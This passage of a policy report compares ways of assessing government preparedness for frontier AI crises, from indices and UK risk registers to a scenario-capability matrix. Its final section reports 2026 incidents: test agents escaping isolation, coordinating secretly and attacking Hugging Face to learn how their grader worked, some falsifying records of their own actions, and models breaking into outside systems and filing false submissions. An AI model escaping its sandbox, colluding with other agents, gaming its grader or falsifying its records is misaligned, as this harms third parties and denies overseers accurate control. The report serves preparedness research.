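In a trial of the framework, Gandhi and colleagues collected public data on Australia and found that 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees had suffered cyberattacks, compared with an OECD average of 19.5%. Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6. It got full marks in an international index for real-time disease surveillance, but only two of six hospitals in a Queensland survey had trained for a chemical or biological attack in the previous year. The researchers concluded that Australia could improve its medical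 stockpiles, government cybersecurity, supply of security specialists, and screening of purchases that could help someone make a weapon.

In their trial, Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate a total score, which would have been hard to interpret because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. Australia scored only 50% on oversight of biological research that could be misused, yet this was the second-best result in the world. Some of the indicators are also weak stand-ins for what planners need to know. For example, they used the number of Australian developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, as a rough guide to the number of cybersecurity professionals, though most programmers have never responded to a cyberattack.

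A developer would use the framework alongside its own tests. Suppose these tests show that a new model can help an unskilled person break into a common type of hospital software. If the assessment finds that a country's hospitals install fixes within days and that a national team can help at any hour, the developer might treat the danger there as moderate. If hospitals take six weeks, the developer could test the model's hacking ability more thoroughly, make the model refuse more requests, or wait until the software suppliers have issued a fix. A government could combine the same two sets of results to decide what to improve first. For example, if a test showed that models give useful help with biology, it would be more urgent for Australia to introduce the rules on DNA screening that it lacks.

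Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers might adjust their safeguards to the preparedness of different countries. This would give limited protection against hacking, because attackers can target other countries. A criminal in a well-defended country could use the less restricted version of the model available there against hospitals in a poorly defended one. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't vary the safeguards by country. Assessing preparedness would probably be more useful for deciding when to release a model and which governments to warn first.

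The framework also leaves out loss of control. Gandhi and colleagues considered including it but judged that researchers had not yet defined the risk clearly enough to measure a society's capacity to deal with it. A country could therefore do well on every indicator even if nobody there has considered how to stop a model that copies itself onto rented computers.

### Twenty-four countries and the risks of frontier AI

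Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the most detailed comparison of countries' preparedness for these risks, which appeared in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in November 2026. They did the work for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The comparison covers 24 countries. Thirteen have high incomes, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. Eight have upper-middle incomes, including China, Brazil and South Africa. The other three are Egypt, Ethiopia and India.

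The assessment has six dimensions:

- institutions, meaning laws, regulators and the resources behind them;
- technical safety, meaning the expertise to test models and control dangerous abilities;
- outside checks on whether developers keep their safety commitments, together with incident reporting;
- monitoring of risks and response to incidents;
- accountability, including responsibility for AI agents, open models and supply chains;
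- cooperation with other countries, training and public information.

These contain 22 indicators, each based on a handful of yes-or-no questions, 130 in all. The assessors looked for answers in laws, official websites, standards catalogues and the membership lists of international bodies. They recorded the status of laws and institutions on 31 August 2026. They counted actions, such as investigations and exercises, that took place between the start of 2024 and that date.

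They then placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator, from S at the top through A, B and C to D. A country reaches a tier only if it has a particular combination of arrangements, rather than by adding up points, and the appendix lists the combinations for each indicator. For incident reporting, Tier A requires an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to use it and a published record of an incident that officials have handled. Tier S also requires a formal way to pass the information on, and either coverage of near misses or an official response to incidents listed in public databases. A channel with no legal duty and no such record earns Tier B.

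Qiao and colleagues describe countries in Tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements". The table gives the share of countries in those two tiers for 15 of the indicators. Each country accounts for about four percentage points.

| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries in Tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
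| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Coordination between agencies, and dedicated regulators | More than half |
| Taking part in international bodies | More than half |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Public disclosure and records of safety commitments | More than 40% |
| Independent verification | More than 40% |
| Incident response, recovery and review | About 40% |
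| Adversarial testing of models and systems | Under 40% |
| Permissions, responsibility and records for AI agents | About a third |
| Cross-border alerts and joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Legal division of responsibility | About a quarter |
| Deployment controls and limits on what systems may do | About a fifth |

Governments have made the most progress on routine administrative work, such as adopting standards, naming a regulator and attending international meetings, and the least on arrangements they would need in an emergency. About two-thirds of the countries have a stable way to watch for risks, but only about a quarter have one for learning of incidents from the companies and public bodies that experience them. Fewer than 30% are prepared for a model spreading from one country to another, in the sense that they have both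 practised handling an AI incident with foreign counterparts and have either an arrangement for sharing information or a record of issuing joint warnings.

The shares are not directly comparable, because Tier A is harder to reach in some areas than in others. A country gets Tier A for standards if it has published national AI standards (which may be copies of international ones), belongs to the relevant international committee and has one further arrangement, such as a work plan. Tier A for deployment controls requires that an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A country whose regulator has full legal powers but has had no occasion to use them would get Tier B at best. More than a fifth of the countries may therefore have the power to stop a system, although the strict test shows which of them have used it.

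The test for incident response is easier. A country can reach Tier A with an emergency plan that covers AI, rules for coordination between agencies and a single exercise. About 60% of the countries still fall short, which is more worrying than the figure for deployment controls.

High-income countries are better prepared overall, with stronger rules, research, testing and specialised bodies. Upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer countries are similarly prepared overall, far below the high-income group. Upper-middle-income countries have made progress with institutions and with monitoring and response, but are weaker on accountability and on international coordination and capacity building. The poorer group has its largest gaps in technical safety and accountability, though it is so small that a change in Ethiopia alone could alter its results. The IMF's index, by contrast, shows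 a clear gap between emerging and low-income economies, probably in part because it counts telephone lines, servers and schooling, which cost much more than a reporting rule.

Qiao and colleagues warn that a country may have an arrangement even if no evidence of it was found. Governments differ in how much they publish, and some are likely to keep crisis plans secret. The assessors also counted only rules and channels that specifically mention AI. An official who can order any dangerous computer system to shut down under a general cybersecurity law might be well placed to stop a rogue model, but that law would not add to the country's score on these indicators.

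Many contributors came from the countries under assessment. The writing group worked at Chinese universities and institutes and at the World Internet Conference, and the companies that provided content or comments include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and the model developer MiniMax. Experts from British, French and German institutions also took part. These ties do not show that the results favour anyone, and Qiao and colleagues reduced the temptation to favour some countries by declining to publish overall scores or ranks. The tier rules are detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the assessment for a country they know well, but until somebody does, readers have to trust judgements made partly by people with an interest in the outcome.

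The assessment also leaves out military AI, though Qiao and colleagues call it an important part of AI safety governance. In several countries, the armed forces and intelligence services may have some of the best technical staff and the fastest emergency procedures. They may also run some of the most dangerous systems, so the omission could make a country look either less prepared or safer than it is.

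### Readiness inside one institution

A national result is a poor guide to whether a particular ministry or hospital is ready. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a six-part framework for public bodies such as courts, regulators and large agencies. The framework is meant to work whether AI progress slows, continues at its current rate or accelerates.

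In a hypothetical benefits office, a model drafts decisions on claims, and a staff member follows what new models can do. The office classifies each use by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the work and how easily staff can reverse a mistake. It agrees on if-then rules in advance. For example, an independent review starts automatically if the supplier gives the model the ability to change records by itself. The office combines several safeguards, such as access limits, activity logs and human checks, because any one of them may fail. It redesigns staff work so that a named person has the authority and time to overrule the model. It reviews all of this every three or six months, including near misses.

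Xavier built the framework from existing research and official reports and has not tested it in practice. The framework also has no scale for rating institutions, so two agencies could both claim to have all six parts even if only one of them reads its incident reports.

The framework that Legara and colleagues published in May 2026 is narrower and leads to a firmer conclusion. Its users assess whether one institution is ready to use one AI system at a given scale, and choose one of four stages: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for broader use. Legara and colleagues deliberately avoid a score. A project has to stop if nobody has established that two offices may legally share the data, but an institution with too few trained staff may still run a small pilot with closer supervision.

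One of the two cases Legara and colleagues describe was a tool that analyses recordings of children reading aloud to identify those who may need help with early learning. The team had first planned a different project but abandoned it because the data it needed did not exist. Before the new tool could go beyond a limited pilot, internal reviewers set conditions that had little to do with its accuracy. They restricted who could see a child's risk score, required measures to prevent stigmatising labels and asked for a formal process for getting children help. They also wanted a plan for continuing the work if the leadership changed. Both cases come from one school system, and Legara and colleagues say that independent teams should try the framework in other sectors and countries before anyone recommends it for general use.

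National assessments would improve if they, too, did not average their scores. Marenia has no power to suspend a cloud account overnight, and this is a blocking deficit that more science graduates or faster broadband would not make up for. The tier rules of the 24-country assessment partly follow this logic, but the IMF and Oxford indices do not.

### From published documents to working capacity

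Public documents are the easiest evidence to collect, but they can be misleading. Egypt and Serbia score a perfect 100 for policy capacity in the Oxford index, while Switzerland scores 39. Countries get credit in this category for a clear national plan for AI, and Egypt recently launched a new one. The scores are weak evidence that the Swiss government is less than half as able to carry out a policy. Since a strategy also costs much less than a team of model testers, a government that wants a better rank has a reason to start with the strategy.

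Australia shows the same gap within one country. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, placed it in the top tier of its 2024 cybersecurity index, as a model for other countries. In the same year, the Australian government found that only 15% of its entities met the required cybersecurity practices. Governments can also do more in practice than their documents show. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* describes a survey of 60 economies, which found that officials often use AI informally and that access to the tools is outpacing official guidance. An assessor who read only the guidance would underestimate both how much these governments use AI and how exposed they are.

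Surveying governments directly avoids some of these problems but leaves gaps when governments don't take part. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* scores central governments on their answers to a survey about AI strategies, oversight bodies and actual use. It has no 2025 results for Germany or the United States because neither took part. The OECD has also built a separate index of how countries carry out its recommendations on trustworthy AI. According to Xavier, the OECD warns that comparable data are scarce and that policies change quickly.

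A more serious weakness is that nobody has checked any of these indices against how countries perform in an AI crisis, so a high score may not predict a good response. In 2019 the first Global Health Security Index, which measures preparedness for epidemics, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Covid-19 reached both within months, and both ended up with high death rates for rich countries. The pandemic showed that a country can have laboratories, plans and experts and still respond badly because its leaders delay or its agencies do not cooperate. One pandemic does not make such an index worthless, however, and Gandhi and colleagues rely on a later edition for much of their Australian data.

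The individual indicators are more useful to a government than the total score. Officials can use the 130 questions in the 24-country assessment to check fairly quickly whether their country has a channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them and an emergency plan that mentions AI. A "no" confirmed with the responsible ministry is a definite gap, but a "yes" is much less informative because a plan may name an agency that has no staff on duty at weekends. To find such problems, officials have to work through a specific emergency and see who would do what, which is the purpose of capability-based planning.

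## How can a government find out what it would need?

Governments generally choose which emergencies to prepare for by listing what could go wrong and ranking the events by their estimated likelihood and harm. Ranking works better for floods, which have happened many times, than for AI emergencies, which have few precedents. In capability-based planning, officials instead imagine a wide range of crises, work out what the government would have to do in each, and build the abilities that would help in many of them.

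### How the UK ranks its risks

Britain documents its system for ranking risks unusually well. Officials keep a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publish a public version, most recently the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). Its companion, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), explains the method. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They place it on a grid with five levels of likelihood, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and five levels of impact, from minor to catastrophic. The register covers 87 individual risks and eight linked scenarios. Officials rate a pandemic from an unknown pathogen as catastrophic, with a likelihood of 5–25%.

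Suppose officials want to add the risk that a frontier model escapes its developer's control within five years and causes a catastrophe. One group of experts puts the likelihood at 0.1% and another at 10%. The lower figure puts the risk in the bottom band, while the higher one puts it in the same square as the pandemic. Disagreement this wide is realistic, since Mengesha and colleagues note that expert forecasts of AI progress differ by orders of magnitude. If officials write down 1% as a compromise, they hide the disagreement and learn nothing about the risk.

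The security assessment's cut-offs are a further problem. Mengesha and colleagues criticise it for excluding emerging risks more than two years away, and any risk with an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. According to the guide, the two-year limit now applies only to malicious threats such as cyberattacks, because these change quickly, while accidents and natural hazards have a five-year horizon. But an AI-assisted attack is a malicious threat, and a government may need more than two years to pass a law and recruit a team to deal with it. The likelihood floor requires officials to estimate how likely an unprecedented event is before they can decide whether to consider it. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton warned a House of Lords committee that the assessment handled both hard-to-estimate risks and unlikely disasters poorly.

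The UK also separates acute risks, sudden events that require an emergency response, from chronic risks, which cause harm over years. AI is one of the 26 chronic risks in the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which AI escapes human control. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer for the Cabinet Office, Jarvis (2026) replied that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and that the technology department kept a separate AI risk register, which did include loss of control.

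This classification suits some of AI's effects, such as a gradual loss of jobs or of trust in the news, but not a model that copies itself onto rented servers overnight. The register covers some AI emergencies indirectly. Officials must show how chronic risks could worsen acute ones, and the 2026 edition adds cyberattacks on water systems and data infrastructure. An AI-assisted attack on a water company therefore fits an existing entry, but a model that acts under nobody's direction is much harder to place.

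### A correct forecast and the wrong preparations

Pandemic influenza topped the UK risk register from 2008 to 2020, a reasonable ranking that experts across the Western world shared. The problem was that officials planned for no other disease on a pandemic scale, as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* describes. By 2019 their influenza scenario assumed that half the population would fall ill and 820,000 people would die. A separate scenario for other new diseases drew on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 and assumed 2,000 cases and 200 deaths.

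The UK correctly forecast a pandemic but prepared for the wrong one. In the influenza scenario, officials assumed they could not stop the disease from spreading. In the SARS scenario, they assumed basic contact tracing would stop it. They did not consider a new disease that spread as widely as influenza and required contact tracing for a whole country. Mengesha and colleagues add that the preparations failed to anticipate transmission by people without symptoms.

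The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that officials should give less weight to likelihood and base decisions on impact and preparedness instead. On impact and preparedness, it agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*, which had examined the 2019 assessment for the Cabinet Office. The Inquiry also recommended replacing single worst cases with a wider range of scenarios. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reported that the Cabinet Office was reviewing the method, including the use of several scenarios for each risk, and would introduce changes from 2027.

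Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, gave the Inquiry the main argument against using many scenarios. She said that officials could not reasonably plan for everything, and that the unit lacked the staff to develop several pandemic scenarios. This objection is strong if every scenario needs its own plan, but weaker if officials use short scenarios only to find out which abilities are needed in many of them, and then prepare those.

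### Planning under deep uncertainty

The Inquiry's criticism applies more strongly to AI, because the uncertainty is deeper. Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree how likely different outcomes are, and may not know the full range of them. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary risk, which people can reduce by collecting data and calculating probabilities.

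Researchers developed methods for such situations in the early 2000s, and planners have since used them in American defence, financial supervision and Dutch flood protection. Planners who use one of these methods, Robust Decision Making, prefer measures that work acceptably in many futures to the measure that works best in the most likely one. For example, Marenia might have money for either a system that detects stolen model weights or a crisis team that is on call at all hours. Its ministers should buy the detection system if they know that theft is the main danger. Otherwise, the crisis team is the safer choice because it would be of some use in almost any emergency.

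Preparing for one danger can also leave a country less ready for others. Tim Watson, a cybersecurity professor, supported listing specific dangers but warned that people who optimise for the list often damage general resilience. He was speaking to the UK House of Lords committee that produced the 2021 report *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister, told the same committee that the UK was weakest at flexible responses, meaning those that do not depend on correctly predicting what will happen.

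Under this approach, planners agree in advance on signposts, which are observable changes that would make them revise the plan. Developers' if-then commitments also don't depend on predicting dates. Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments need the same arrangement on a larger scale, with the people, legal powers and resources settled well before a model crosses a threshold.

### From scenarios to capabilities

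In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues, a team of five from the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, turned these principles into a procedure for AI crises. They started with four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological harm and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they chose three questions, which they call axes, each with two possible answers.

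| Threat class | The three axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is the AI capability in a few hands or widespread? Is the harm tangible or intangible? Have AI systems begun to improve themselves repeatedly? |
| Concentration of power | Does anyone intend the outcome? Does the actor have authority to use AI for this purpose? Does the AI act alone, or does a person approve the decisive step? |
| AI and biology | Does anyone intend the outcome? Does the actor have authority to use AI for this purpose? Is the capability in a few hands or widespread? |
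| AI and cyberattacks | Does anyone intend the outcome? Is the capability in a few hands or widespread? Does the AI act alone, or does a person approve the decisive step? |

Three axes with two answers each give 2³ = 8 combinations per class, or 32 in total. The team looked for a scenario to fit each combination so that the collection would cover very different crises, including unlikely ones. In one kind of cyber crisis, for instance, criminals use a widely available model and approve each break-in themselves. If all three answers change, the crisis could be an accident at a single company whose agent breaks into outside systems without anyone's approval. A planner who relied on recent news might think of only one of these.

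The library contains 28 scenarios (29 in one of the charts), so it does not cover every combination. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team preferred the more severe ones. The library is therefore useful for stress tests, but capabilities suited to moderate crises may score lower than they should.

The team then listed what a government might need to be able to do. They define each capability as a function × target pair, meaning an action and what the government acts on. "Contain × compute", for example, is the ability to cut off the hardware running a dangerous model. They collected 65 pairs from research on AI governance and incident response, and do not consider the list exhaustive. A capability is something a government would need, whether or not any government has it. A government's capacity is how much of that capability it has.

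Next, a rater judges each capability in each scenario. Timing matters because cutting off one data centre may stop an escaped model in the first hour but achieve nothing once copies are running in ten countries. The rater therefore divides the scenario into points in time and finds the earliest at which the need has arisen, a well-meaning government would know and agree that it should act, and the action could still reach its target. The rater also assumes that earlier links in the response are missing and later ones are in place, so each capability gets credit only for its own contribution.

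Three of the ratings are yes-or-no gates, recorded as 1 or 0:

- applicable (A): the capability meets a need that arises in the scenario;
- deployable (D): a competent government could put it into use in time without having prepared it specifically;
- necessary (N): it has no realistic substitute, and the response would fail without it.

Two more ratings use three-point scales. Effectiveness (E) runs from 1, when the outcome would be the same as doing nothing, to 3, when the capability changes the course of the crisis. Externalities (X) measure the burden of the government's own action, from 1, when it takes only money and effort, to 3, when the harm would last for years after the action ended or would fall on people who had little to fear from the original danger. Each scenario also has a severity (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to humanity's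 existence.

The last step is to choose a decision rule and count. A capability's no-regret score is the number of scenarios in which it applies, helps at least partly and does no severe harm:

no-regret score = |{s : A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2}|

Here s is a scenario, and the vertical bars mean "the number of". Governments with other priorities can apply other rules to the same ratings.

| Rule | Which scenarios count | What the government wants |
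|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Help in as many futures as possible |
| Decisive-only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | Only capabilities that change the course of a crisis |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | Help that costs other people nothing |
| Load-bearing | N = 1, E ≥ 2 | No gap that would make the whole response fail |
| Worst-case | N = 1, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | Insurance against existential threats |

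None of the rules uses the deployable gate, which is meant to separate capabilities a government can improvise from those it must build in advance.

### A worked example

The ratings in this matrix are invented. The matrix covers three capabilities and four scenarios, and shows only effectiveness and externalities. Every capability is applicable unless marked otherwise.

| Capability | A model copies itself onto rented servers | Criminals use AI to attack hospitals | Terrorists use AI to make and release a pathogen | Officials use AI to seize power |
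|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call up a crisis team (mobilise × institutions) | E2, X1 | E2, X1 | E2, X1 | E2, X1 |
| Warn the public (inform × public) | E1, X2 | E2, X1 | E3, X1 | E2, X2 |
| Cut off computing (contain × compute) | E3, X2 | E3, X2 | Not applicable | E3, X3 |

Cutting off computing comes too late in the pathogen scenario because the terrorists no longer need the model. In the seizure of power, it would work but do great harm, because the plotters run their system on the same machines as the courts and hospitals. A public warning does little against a model on rented servers, but it could save many lives in an epidemic.

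| Rule | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Crisis team (4 scenarios) | Public warning (3) | Cutting off computing (2) |
| Decisive-only | Cutting off computing (2) | Public warning (1) | Crisis team (0) |

The two rules give opposite rankings. The crisis team helps somewhat in every scenario but doesn't change the course of any of them. Cutting off computing is decisive in two scenarios and useless or harmful in the others. A government with money for two capabilities might sensibly choose these two, although neither rule alone would lead it to pick both.

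The example also shows a weakness in the no-regret rule. Mengesha and colleagues say no-regret capabilities never backfire, but their formula counts only the scenarios in which a capability passes. Cutting off computing would do severe harm during the seizure of power, yet the formula doesn't lower its score for that. A capability could therefore rank first and still be dangerous in several scenarios. To guard against this, officials could also count the scenarios in which X = 3.

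So far, each scenario has counted equally. Suppose a minister believes that the escaped model is seven times as likely as each of the other crises and weights it accordingly. Under the no-regret rule, the crisis team then scores 10, cutting off computing scores 8 and the public warning scores 3, so cutting off computing moves ahead of the public warning. Adding six near-copies of the escape scenario to the library would have the same effect. The choice of scenarios can therefore act as an unstated forecast, which is why Mengesha and colleagues fix their axes before they collect any scenarios.

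### What the pilot found

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and its members gave the ratings themselves. They present the results mainly as an illustration of the method.

All but one of the 13 capabilities would generally have to be prepared in advance. Mengesha and colleagues compared the share of cases in which a capability was applicable with the share in which a government could also improvise it. The gap was largest in the less familiar crises, at 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. This is plausible because most governments already have health agencies and cybersecurity teams, while few have an office that deals with software that is out of human control.

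A response to loss of control would also need unusually many capabilities at once. In one such scenario, 12 of the 13 capabilities were both useful and impossible to replace, whereas biological scenarios had few indispensable capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only part of the set might in effect have nothing. If all 12 had to work, and each independently had a 90% chance of working, the response would succeed only about 28% of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). In practice, a partial response might still limit the damage, which a yes-or-no rating of necessity can't show. Even so, the result suggests that closing one gap may leave most of the problem unsolved.

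Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and taking joint action with other countries, came first or close to first under most of the rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if a larger study confirms this, governments could start work before they agree on how likely the dangers are or how much risk to accept. Some of the agreement comes from the formulas, because under four of the five rules a capability passes if its effectiveness is at least 2. The decisive-only rule requires a 3. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use passed in 32%, the highest share of any capability.

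Nine of the 13 capabilities were already useful in global catastrophes. Preparing for existential scenarios added only four more, all forms of containment, applied to computing, models, systems in use and infrastructure.

One scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", had no indispensable capability. Either the list of capabilities lacks something important, or an emergency response is the wrong way to deal with a country that gains dominance through AI. Scenarios within the same class also differed about as much as the classes did. A government that prepares for "AI cyberattacks" as a single category may therefore repeat the mistake of preparing for pandemics as if they were all alike.

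Based on the pilot, Mengesha and colleagues recommend two inexpensive measures. A government can assign a lead institution to each class of crisis in advance and check its working contacts with developers, companies that use the developers' models, and foreign regulators. They cite research from the think tank Chatham House, which found that governments built such networks during, rather than before, the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19. This history supports the two measures better than the pilot's scores do.

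### What the matrix leaves open

Expert time limits the method more than a shortage of scenarios does. A full matrix has 65 × 28 = 1,820 combinations, each needing up to five ratings, so one complete set could take 9,100 judgements. The team also tested whether language models could give some of the ratings, but says such ratings must first be checked against expert opinion.

Some ratings would still be informed guesses even with more raters. For example, no government has ever cut off a self-copying model across several countries, so raters have no precedent for judging how well that would work. Mengesha and colleagues ask raters to write down their reasons before scoring, which makes disagreements easier to examine but doesn't settle them. They also acknowledge that another team would have chosen different threat classes and axes, and that weighting every scenario equally is itself a choice.

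The results give an order of priority but not a budget. A capability that costs only money gets the best possible rating for externalities, whether it costs €1 million or €1 billion. If Marenia had €30 million to spend, its officials would still have to find out what each capability costs and how much of it the money would buy.

Mengesha and colleagues also leave out the capacity each country already has. They assume a generally competent government, so every country has to audit its own capacity. They don't specify when a government should invest in a capability it does not need yet. Signposts could show when to invest, but somebody would have to choose them and watch for them.

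### Precedents in Britain and America

Governments have derived capabilities from scenarios before. The US Department of Homeland Security published its Target Capabilities List in 2007, using 15 national planning scenarios. Twelve of them involved terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that this skewed the list towards terrorism. The scenarios also stayed fixed, so the list continued to reflect the perceived threats of the mid-2000s long afterwards. An AI library would probably go out of date faster. If Marenia drew up its list after a wave of hacking and never revised it, it could end up very well prepared for cyberattacks but have no plan for anything else.

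The closest British equivalent is the National Capabilities Assessment. In 2026 officials reviewed all 23 of the government's response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged their conclusions, with support from the Government Office for Science. The exercise was internal, and the Cabinet Office's progress report mentions "systemic findings" that the government is addressing but does not describe them. The Lords committee complained in 2021 that secrecy around national risk assessment kept outside experts from challenging it. An AI scenario library would be easier to share, since Mengesha and colleagues drew theirs entirely from published sources.

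Officials test the 23 capabilities against worst cases set out in national planning assumptions. This works well for checking whether the country has enough hospital beds or water tankers, but it can show whether anyone could stop a rogue model only if the assumptions include such an event, and the chronic label makes that less likely. Mengesha and colleagues still see the assessment as the natural place for AI crisis planning in the UK, although the government has named no body to work out, across departments, which capabilities an AI crisis would require.

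The UK government also has a set of AI futures. *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the Government Office for Science published in June 2026, combines six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, loss of jobs and international cooperation. It describes five possible worlds:

- Slow Burn, in which AI progress slows and security measures contain most harms;
- Open Frontier, in which progress slows but freely available models nearly match the best, and attackers generally outpace defenders;
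- Augmented Growth, in which AI can do most remote work, people still supervise most tasks, and allies agree on safety standards;
- Transformation Economy, in which AI has similar abilities but displaces many workers, while most of the profits go abroad;
- Take-Off, in which AI surpasses experts at almost every cognitive task, and systems with concealed goals gain control over critical services.

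The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios and assumes no new action by the UK government, so that departments can test different policies in each one. It used a method much like that of Mengesha and colleagues but kept far fewer results. For the original 2023 edition, five uncertainties with two extremes each produced 32 combinations. Researchers cut these to 13 coherent ones, and experts voted for the final five. The 2026 edition separates job losses from AI adoption and adds a more optimistic scenario. Five scenarios are few enough for a minister to remember, but they leave out many combinations that planners may want to test.

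These scenarios are most useful for long-term policy. A health department could ask what Open Frontier would mean for hospitals, and conclude that it should assume well-equipped attackers when it buys new systems. But it could not learn from the descriptions who would disconnect a hospital network at three in the morning. To work that out, planners need a specific event within a scenario and a list of the tasks it would require.

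Mengesha and colleagues checked their crises against the five worlds and found, in a first assessment, that every crisis was possible in at least two of them. A department that accepts the official scenarios therefore cannot easily dismiss the crises as far-fetched. However, most of the crises suited Take-Off better than Slow Burn, in which only about 14% were possible. If AI progress slowed sharply, a government that had relied on this library would have prepared for some crises that could no longer happen.

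| Approach | Source of the scenarios | Result | Main weakness for AI planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Target Capabilities List (2007) | 15 fixed national scenarios | A list of capabilities | Twelve scenarios involved terrorism |
| UK National Capabilities Assessment (2026) | Worst cases in national planning assumptions | An internal review of 23 capabilities | The national register treats AI as a chronic risk |
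| *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) | Six uncertainties, narrowed by experts | Five descriptions of the world in 2030 | No list of what the government must be able to do |
| Mengesha and colleagues' matrix (2026) | Three axes for each of four threat classes | Capabilities ranked under several rules | Ratings for only 13 of 65 capabilities |

The British government could combine these approaches without creating a new system. Officials could place specific crises inside the five worlds, use the matrix to identify the capabilities that recur, and add those to the next National Capabilities Assessment to find out which of them the country has. Marenia could start smaller, with a few officials who replace the invented ratings in the worked example's four scenarios with their own and then call the people who would have to act.

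## Could governments handle an AI emergency today?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several developers left their closed test environments and broke into real organisations' computers. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among those developers. The known damage was small, but the response involved the same steps that a serious emergency would require: noticing that something was wrong, finding out which system was responsible, stopping it and warning others. In the best-documented cases, companies did nearly all of this themselves and governments heard about it afterwards.

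### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, and it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet through a shared internal service. Many were stuck on tasks that had no solution, and they began to look outside OpenAI for ways to pass the test. Within days they had run programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

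OpenAI invited three researchers from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments.

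METR also corrected the first public account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, it said they had broken in to get the test's answers. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the marking software worked, because they wrongly expected it to check how they had got each answer. An emergency team that believed the first account would have concentrated on protecting the answers while the agents were researching ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Any investigator, public or private, would depend on those records, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications of this kind.

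The investigation had limits. The researchers spent only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the material. They did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says it noted any important removals in the text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that, while editing, it considered whether the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A public investigator with a legal right to the records would not have had to worry about being invited back.

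### Claude models outside their tests

Anthropic disclosed two groups of incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, it announced that Claude models had broken into outside systems four times during cybersecurity tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and found no attempt at concealment.

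The October disclosures mostly concerned ordinary use of websites. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. In July another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police through a website about unsolved murders.

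### Who noticed, and when

The table compares the attack on Hugging Face with the false tip, using the companies' published accounts and Hoefer's report.

| | Attack on Hugging Face | False tip to Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs | Late May: an OpenAI team sees agents posting messages and reaching the internet | None reported |
| What happened | From 11 July: agents break into Hugging Face | July: a Claude model submits the tip |
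| Who noticed | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, on 19 July | Anthropic, in late September |
| When authorities learned | By 16 July, when Hugging Face told law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible | Early October, from Anthropic |
| Who identified the source | OpenAI, on 20 July | Anthropic |
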